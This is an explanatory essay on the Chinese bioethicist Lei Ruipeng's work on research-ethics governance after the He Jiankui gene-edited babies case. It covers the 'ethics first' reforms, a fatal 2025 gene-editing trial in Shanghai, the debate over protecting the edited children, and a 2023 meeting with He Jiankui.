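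But reviewing that entry would not have prevented the twins' birth, because He Jiankui filed it after the experiment. Approval has to come before the experiment, and clinics have to refuse to proceed without it. Even then, a scientist willing to forge one approval might forge another, unless the clinic can check the records. The 2019 proposal for an open registry, with compulsory entry before a trial, would partly solve this. Public access also proved useful because it let a reporter find what officials had missed.

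### Did the article introduce "ethics first"?

UESTC claims in Lei's profile that the *Nature* commentary proposed the concepts of "science and technology ethics governance" and "ethics first", and that the 2022 Opinions and other central documents adopted them. "Ethics governance" is in the title of the Opinions, and "ethics first" heads their list of requirements, as it did in the July 2021 draft translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

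The commentary was not necessarily their source, because the term "ethical governance" was already in use. From 2006 the European Commission funded BIONET, a project with Chinese partners on the "ethical governance" of biological and biomedical research.

The claim about "ethics first" is harder to settle because it is unclear whether anyone used the Chinese phrase before Lei, Zhai and Qiu did in their essay that summer. The first of the six remedies expresses the idea, but the idea is older. Zhang Zhihao's report of February 2019 already described a push for a system to approve research before it begins.

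The phrase "ethics first" also sets a weaker requirement in the Opinions than in Lei's work. Lei means that no project should start until provisional rules exist, whereas the Opinions call for attention to prevention and to ethics throughout research, which a ministry could claim to provide without delaying any project. *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, describes the policy as a substantial shift after the gene-edited babies but finds some of the current rules vague about implementation.

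The order of events can't show how much influence Lei had, because the scandal prompted both the commentary and the reforms. The evidence that officials listened to her circle in private is stronger. Joy Zhang reports in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* that two ministries asked Zhai in 2015 to draft a response to the controversy over Huang Junjiu's embryo research. Qiu told Cohen that health officials had often accepted the bioethicists' suggestions when drafting rules. Lei's consultations on the 2023 Measures are the most direct evidence of her own influence, though it is not known which clauses, if any, came from her. The commentary probably repeated in public, more forcefully, much of what the four were already telling officials.

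### A death in Shanghai

The 2025 trial that Qiu Renzong criticized was a hard test of the new rules. A six-year-old girl died in the trial, which took place at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that delays development but does not usually threaten life. In 2023 her family approached Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (not the bioethicist Qiu Renzong). His team designed a treatment for her using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA. Viruses would carry the editor into the fluid around her brain and spinal cord.

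City investigators reported their findings in November 2026, and CCTV News (2026) published them in full in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* ("Shanghai announces the findings on the gene-editing study"). The hospital's ethics committee had asked for more safety data, did not get them, and approved the trial anyway on 2 January 2025. A report on tests in monkeys was ready on 17 February. All four monkeys given a similar treatment had moderate to severe liver damage, and one also had kidney damage, according to Qi Zhi's (2026) commentary in *China Science Daily*, *前沿生命医学探索必须有伦理刹车* ("Frontier life-science research needs ethical brakes"). Zilong Qiu's team did not promptly pass the results to the head of the clinical study.

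The family signed the consent form three days after the monkey report. The form mentioned serious complications but did not emphasize the risk of death. The girl received the injection on 24 March and died a week later of damage caused by clots in her small blood vessels, which the committee attributed to the treatment.

Her family had paid for much of the work. They gave 5.34 million yuan in donations, mostly for making the viruses and testing them in animals, and about 1.06 million yuan more in money and gifts to members of the team, of which the paper's first author, who worked at the hospital, took 900,000 yuan. This was a clear conflict of interest, and Zhang and Lei had warned about private funding two years earlier. The private money did not exempt the study from the 2023 Measures, which plainly covered the hospital where the trial took place, but it gave people who should have been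 cautious a reason to go ahead.

The public record was also incomplete. Zhang Ling (2026) reported in *《科学》报道6岁女童接受基因编辑试验后死亡 涉事医学院回应：在调查中* ("Medical school says it is investigating girl's death after gene-editing trial") that the authorities fined the hospital about $3,600 in September 2025, partly because it had not registered the trial as commercially funded. Neither the trial records nor the team's *Nature* paper mentioned the death. The public learned of it in July 2026 from Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026) and a joint report in *Science*. *Nature* then opened an investigation (Retraction Watch, 2026).

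The serious penalties came only in November, when the authorities dismissed Zilong Qiu and the first author and barred both from state research projects for five years. They also removed the head of the ethics committee's office and gave the committee's chair a Party warning. So the "severe" penalties that Lei and her co-authors had wanted did exist by then, but the first response to a child's death was a small fine.

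In one respect the case is more troubling for ethics review than that of He Jiankui, who forged his approval. In Shanghai, a real committee noticed that the safety evidence was missing and approved the work anyway. Training alone would probably not have helped. Zilong Qiu had signed the scientists' condemnation of He in 2018, according to 果壳's *一个6岁女孩的悲剧，和一篇删掉了她的《自然》论文* (2026) ("A six-year-old girl's tragedy, and the *Nature* paper that cut her out"). Lei has made no known public comment on the case.

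The case supports the 2019 essay's call for review above the level of the hospital. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) repeats the finding in *Science* that the trial went ahead under a provision that required no approval from national regulators. An outside committee with no colleagues on the project and no financial stake in it would have found it easier to insist on the missing data.

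A national regulation on new biomedical technologies took effect on 1 May 2026, more than seven years after the National Health Commission's first draft. It is weaker than the draft on approval, because hospitals must file clinical studies with the commission but need its approval only to offer a new technology as a regular treatment.

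## The debate over the gene-edited children and open discussion in China

Between 2020 and 2023 Lei also argued in public about the He Jiankui case itself, beginning with the verdict.

### The charge of illegal medical practice

In their January 2020 essay for The Hastings Center, Lei and Qiu Renzong called it "ridiculous" that a scandal over heritable genome editing had been reduced to a case of illegal medical practice. The charge concerned He Jiankui's lack of a license and was not specific to genome editing. But the court also criticized the editing itself. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the judges said He and his accomplices had deliberately broken regulations and medical ethics, and had used a technique in fertility treatment before anyone had shown it to be safe or effective.

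But Lei and Qiu pointed out that these were breaches of administrative rules and ethical norms, not crimes. The court could use Article 336 of the Criminal Law, on practicing medicine without a license, because a clinical trial counts as medical activity. Li (2026) likewise finds in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* that China had no systematic criminal law on gene editing before the scandal.

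Lei and Qiu praised the court for listing the ethical wrongs anyway, which they took as an attempt to fill the gap. The praise is strange, because listing those wrongs makes it less clear what the three years in prison were for. Lei and Qiu also complained that the reported wording was ambiguous and that the public had a right to know more. According to Zhang, some Chinese academics had the opposite worry, that even the charge of illegal practice was hard to justify because there was too little medical evidence at the time that the experiment had done severe harm. The specific offense that China created in December 2020 largely resolves both complaints.

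The two authors also hoped that the new Civil Code would contain several ethical requirements, but it included less than they wanted. According to Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Back into the Future*, the relevant article requires research on human genes and embryos to comply with laws, administrative rules and guidelines, so the detailed requirements are still in those other documents.

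Lei and Qiu wrote that the lack of disclosure and the payments for secrecy made the consent invalid, but they did not explain why. The usual objection to large payments is that they tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Couples who have been paid to keep a trial secret also can't easily ask an outside doctor whether it is a good idea. This argument is narrower than the one Lei and her co-authors made in 2019, that nobody knew enough to inform the parents properly. It is also safer, since it would not rule out every future trial.

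### A plan for the three children

In February 2022, with He Jiankui's release approaching, Lei and Qiu sent a proposal for the children's care to three government bodies: the National Health Commission and the ministries responsible for science and for education. Others had raised the subject before. Within days of the announcement in 2018, Wang and Zhai (2018), in *Gene-edited babies*, had asked for the twins to have privacy and proper care, and National Geographic (2019) noted that the *Nature* commentary also wanted procedures for monitoring and looking after them. The new document was much more specific. According to the South China Morning Post's *Scientists call for China to protect world's first gene-edited babies*, whose reporter saw it, Lei and Qiu proposed:

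- a dedicated "research and care organisation" for the three children, with its own funds
- regular checks of their whole genomes for abnormalities
- special treatment for any disease related to the editing
- primary responsibility for their safety, health and well-being to rest with He Jiankui, with further responsibility for the parents, his former university and the government

It is fair that the man who created the risk should pay for the children's care, but relying on him would have been unwise. He had offered them insurance for their first 18 years, but the insurers would not issue the policies because the babies were born prematurely. In practice, the government would have had to guarantee the care.

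The argument for the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows what risks the children face. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Growing Up with CRISPR* (2022) lists some of the questions in the document: whether the editing left errors, whether the children's genomes will change with age, and whether their own children will inherit the changes.
2. The children cannot protect their own rights and interests, so they are a vulnerable group.
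3. People alive today have moral duties to future generations, whom heritable changes could affect.
4. China should therefore give these children special protection, including the organization and the genome checks.

The second premise is true of every small child, so the argument that these three need something special depends on the first. The conclusion also depends on the practical assumption that a new organization would look after them better than ordinary doctors could. Qiu had another reason for acting early. He expected more such children to be born, either because some country would legalize the technique or because someone else would use it illegally.

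On 13 March, Lei's center in Wuhan and Xiamen University held a free public webinar, attended by nearly 140 people, on how to treat people with edited germlines. The South China Morning Post's *'We should be prepared'* reported that she saw a scientific need for gene editing in both the germline and other cells, and wanted ethical rules for the research and for the treatment of the people it produced. She did not present the plan as a step towards banning the research.

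### Objections and Lei's replies

In *How to protect the first 'CRISPR babies' prompts ethical debate*, Mallapaty (2022) reported for *Nature* that scientists welcomed the discussion but that many feared the plan would mean needless surveillance. On 18 March Joy Zhang chaired an online roundtable with ten panelists, including Lei. The main source for what they said is *The Ethics of Protecting 'CRISPR Babies'* (2022), a summary by Zhang's center at the University of Kent, the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice.

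Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, disputed the first premise. Some people, including some in China, are born with mutations in CCR5, the gene that He Jiankui tried to disable, so he did not think the children should count as unique. Lovell-Badge also objected to the phrase "genetic mayhem", which Lei and Qiu had used for the result of He Jiankui's work, because the children might differ little from other people with natural mutations. Even so, he wanted them to be monitored discreetly. His comparison is limited because the edits that He Jiankui reported did not match the well-studied natural mutation and might have come with changes elsewhere in the genome.

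Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at the University of Edinburgh, thought the third premise was dangerous. If the welfare of hypothetical descendants justifies the protection, it can also justify harming the three living children, for example by monitoring whether and how they reproduce. She also questioned the second premise, because calling people vulnerable can deny them agency. Babies born naturally have mutations too, and nobody puts them under surveillance for it. Singling these three out could therefore cause the discrimination that Lei and Qiu wanted to prevent.

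Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who studies the politics of bioethics, objected to the argument that experts should act because the children were vulnerable. He argued that outsiders share responsibility for these children only if the families invite them to. He warned that the children, who had already been used to demonstrate a technique, might now be used to show how responsible bioethicists were.

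Two critics who were not on the panel disputed the practical assumption. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist, told the South China Morning Post that the children needed dedicated clinician-scientists, not a research center. Doctors, she said, would owe them confidentiality and would be more likely to put the children's interests ahead of science. The German biochemist Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker wanted to avoid disturbing a normal childhood and to postpone further experiments until the children could decide for themselves.

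Lei replied that the text was a preliminary attempt to start a conversation. She said the views of the families and the children should always receive due consideration, and that special protection was meant to give the children a fair chance of a good life, not to deny that they were equals. She agreed with Chan that the needs of present and future people must be balanced, but insisted that the uncertainty called for extra caution, because editing could do severe damage that is hard to detect or measure with current technology. She also put 13 questions to the panel, including whether the children should count as a vulnerable group at all and how protection differs from restriction.

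These replies meet some of the objections. Lei now asks whether the children are a vulnerable group instead of insisting that they are, although a document already sent to three government bodies does more than start a discussion. Her promise to consider the families' views partly meets the objection from Hurlbut, who wanted the families to decide whether experts should be involved. The families may well want help. Ryan Ferrell, a former consultant to He Jiankui who had tried to slow the project down, suggested that they wanted a compassionate, independent medical team, since parents with HIV have reason to fear even a routine clinic visit.

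The appeal to caution does not answer Chan's objection. If current technology can't reliably find the damage, regular genome checks that use it won't either. Testing several tissues once and keeping the samples would probably provide most of the same information, and scientists could reanalyze the samples as methods improved. A single sample might mislead, because an edited embryo can grow into a person whose cells carry different edits. Lei also gave no reason to prefer a research center to Baylis's clinicians.

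The critics may have overstated the burden of monitoring. Jay Johnson, who had his own cells edited at CCR5 in an American HIV trial in 2010, described ten years of follow-up visits as "very short and sweet", although he was an adult who had volunteered.

According to the summary of the roundtable, the participants all objected to "genetic exceptionalism", meaning special treatment of people because of their genes. They thought the children should get the same health care as others, with genetic counseling where relevant. Di Zhang of Peking Union Medical College thought the larger issue was the welfare of Chinese people with HIV. Outdated rules kept couples with HIV out of fertility clinics, which was partly why they had turned to He Jiankui.

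In *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) still sought to protect and support the children, but recommended only that a state-led working group explore feasible ways to do so. They did not repeat the earlier proposal for a research center and regular genome checks, probably because of the criticism.

### The meeting with He Jiankui

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and by November had set up a laboratory in Beijing. He was promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (DMD), an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. He wanted to raise 50 million yuan and start clinical trials by March 2025, and he was already recruiting patients.

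On 11 February 2023 he spoke at an online meeting that Lei convened with Joy Zhang and two US-based researchers, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The four had founded the BioGovernance Commons, a forum for researchers inside and outside China, in 2021. About 110 people from 13 countries attended the meeting, around 70 of them based in China.

Zhang and colleagues explained that there had been no open discussion with He Jiankui in China since 2018. Most people avoided mentioning him in public, which left him free to make unchallenged claims to patients. The organizers also wanted to hear from ordinary scientists. Many Chinese academics need their institution's permission to speak to Western journalists but can talk fairly freely at academic events. The organizers therefore held the meeting mainly in Chinese and limited media access to academic journals and Chinese scholarly media.

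Three other Chinese scientists who use CRISPR, the gene-editing tool in He Jiankui's experiment, also spoke. One of them, Shangxian Xie of HUST, had not known that a study of mouse droppings needed a separate ethics review until his university rejected the application. Lei, who co-chaired, recalled first meeting He Jiankui at a conference at Fudan University on 16–18 November 2018, a week before the news about the twins broke. She had led a session there on possible abuses of genome editing.

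The organizers gave He Jiankui 40 minutes to speak. He used 25, mostly on basics such as the structure of DNA, and spent less than two minutes on his own research. When participants asked how old his patients would be, whether he planned any germline work, and what research the authorities had forbidden him to do, he told them all to email him.

Critics thought the meeting had given him free publicity. In the opening of *Nature*'s report, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Lovell-Badge called it "very disappointing". The anthropologist Eben Kirksey called it a "publicity stunt", and the bioethics campaigner Marcy Darnovsky worried that attention to one man distracted from whether heritable editing has any medical justification, according to Biopolitical Times' *End of an Error?*

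The organizers had expected a stunt. They argued that a public record of He's refusal to answer would still be useful because he was recruiting patients. This is a reasonable defense, but they weakened it by excluding the general press and declining to release the video, so anyone who had not attended had to rely on *Nature* or the organizers' summary.

In that summary, dated two days after the meeting, they claimed to have shown that the DMD project had little substance, prompted Chinese media to challenge it for the first time, and exposed confusion about who was supposed to supervise He Jiankui. They also credited the meeting with his announcement that he would put research before social media promotion. Zhang later wrote that He Jiankui stopped marketing to patients online within 36 hours.

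The meeting may have made it harder for He Jiankui to recruit patients, but he did not stay quiet for long. An Associated Press photograph in the Sentinel Colorado shows the press conference he held in Beijing on 21 February 2023, where he announced that he had a Hong Kong visa for gene-editing research. Hong Kong revoked the visa, saying he had made false statements. That June, Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) described him attempting a comeback from a nearly empty coworking office outside Beijing.

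According to Zhang, the Chinese authorities used *Nature*'s critical article as a reason to silence people who had spoken, and Lei came under "immense pressure". Several Chinese participants had to delete their posts about the event. This account comes from Lei's co-organizers, who had an interest in defending the meeting but knew firsthand what followed.

### The joint statement

On 2 March 2023, more than 200 people joined another online meeting, led by the legal scholar Shi Jiayou and Qiu. The organizers invited Lei and Joy Zhang to contribute. Three days later, 18 academics published a joint statement in Chinese. Zhai published an expanded English version on 10 April in *Chinese academic community speaks out on He Jiankui again* (2023).

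The signatories condemned He Jiankui's refusal to reflect on his crime and his "misleading marketing", and asked regulators to investigate whether he had broken the rules again. They also called for open debate on controversial technologies and more transparent investigations of major ethics cases. Qiu went further, saying in the South China Morning Post article *Ban He Jiankui, creator of gene-edited babies, from experimenting on people* that He Jiankui should not edit genomes at all.

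It is unclear whether Lei signed the statement. She is not among the nine keynote speakers whom Zhai thanked, but that does not show that she didn't sign. Joy Zhang is not among them either, and the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *GSEJ at the Third International Summit* reports that Zhang signed it.

Zhang's center says that the February event led to the March one. That is plausible, but embarrassment at the coverage of the February event may have motivated Chinese academics as much as the discussion did. In the introduction to the English statement, Zhai mentions that event only as a disappointment and quotes the phrase "a publicity stunt" from *Nature*'s report.

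### Political sensitivity and reform

In a March 2023 essay for The Hastings Center, Lei and Joy Zhang concluded that new rules were not enough if academics did not feel safe discussing hard cases. They wrote that public discussion of the case had nearly stopped because Chinese officials and academics saw it as a national disgrace. The details of He Jiankui's sentence and of the limits on his research stayed secret, so scientists and bioethicists could not tell whether he was breaking those limits, and patients heard his claims without hearing the objections.

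They also criticized Western institutions. In 2022 Harvard held a closed discussion with He Jiankui and published no findings, which they thought helped him gain publicity and made China's secrecy look normal.

Well-informed people disagreed about what He Jiankui was allowed to do. In 2020 Lei and Qiu wrote that the authorities had banned him from assisted reproduction and from applying for public research funds. Zhai, then acting head of the health commission's ethics committee, wrote in 2023 that they had also banned him from any further gene-editing research. If Zhai was right, He Jiankui's new laboratory breached the ban from the start, and nobody had visibly enforced it.

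The argument is weaker as an account of reform in general, because China passed a new criminal law and rewrote its ethics review rules while the subject was taboo. Secrecy mainly made it harder to enforce the rules and learn from the case.

The taboo also had limits. The academics released their statement on the morning the National People's Congress opened, a time when the government is especially intolerant of dissent. Peng Yaojin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences read it out at the international genome-editing summit in London. Condemning He Jiankui as a group was probably safer than hosting him, which Lei had done.

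Some rules on openness have since changed. According to Zhang, from 20 April 2023 hearings on research misconduct were to be public by default, and decisions in cases of wide public concern were to be published automatically. The death in the Shanghai gene-editing trial suggests that practice has improved less, since the public learned of it from journalists rather than the authorities. The city eventually published its full findings, which the court in He Jiankui's case did not do.

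### The children since 2022

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the government has set up the organization Lei and Qiu proposed, or any other scheme for the three children. He Jiankui has said that they live "normal, peaceful" lives, but no independent doctor has publicly confirmed this. He has not published his original data. In autumn 2024, the Journal of Medical Ethics blog reported that he would publish his 2018 papers only in *Nature* or *Science*.

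The silence may mean that the families have the privacy Lei's critics wanted for them, or that nobody is looking after the children's particular needs. The twins are now eight, and in a few years they will be able to say for themselves what help they want.
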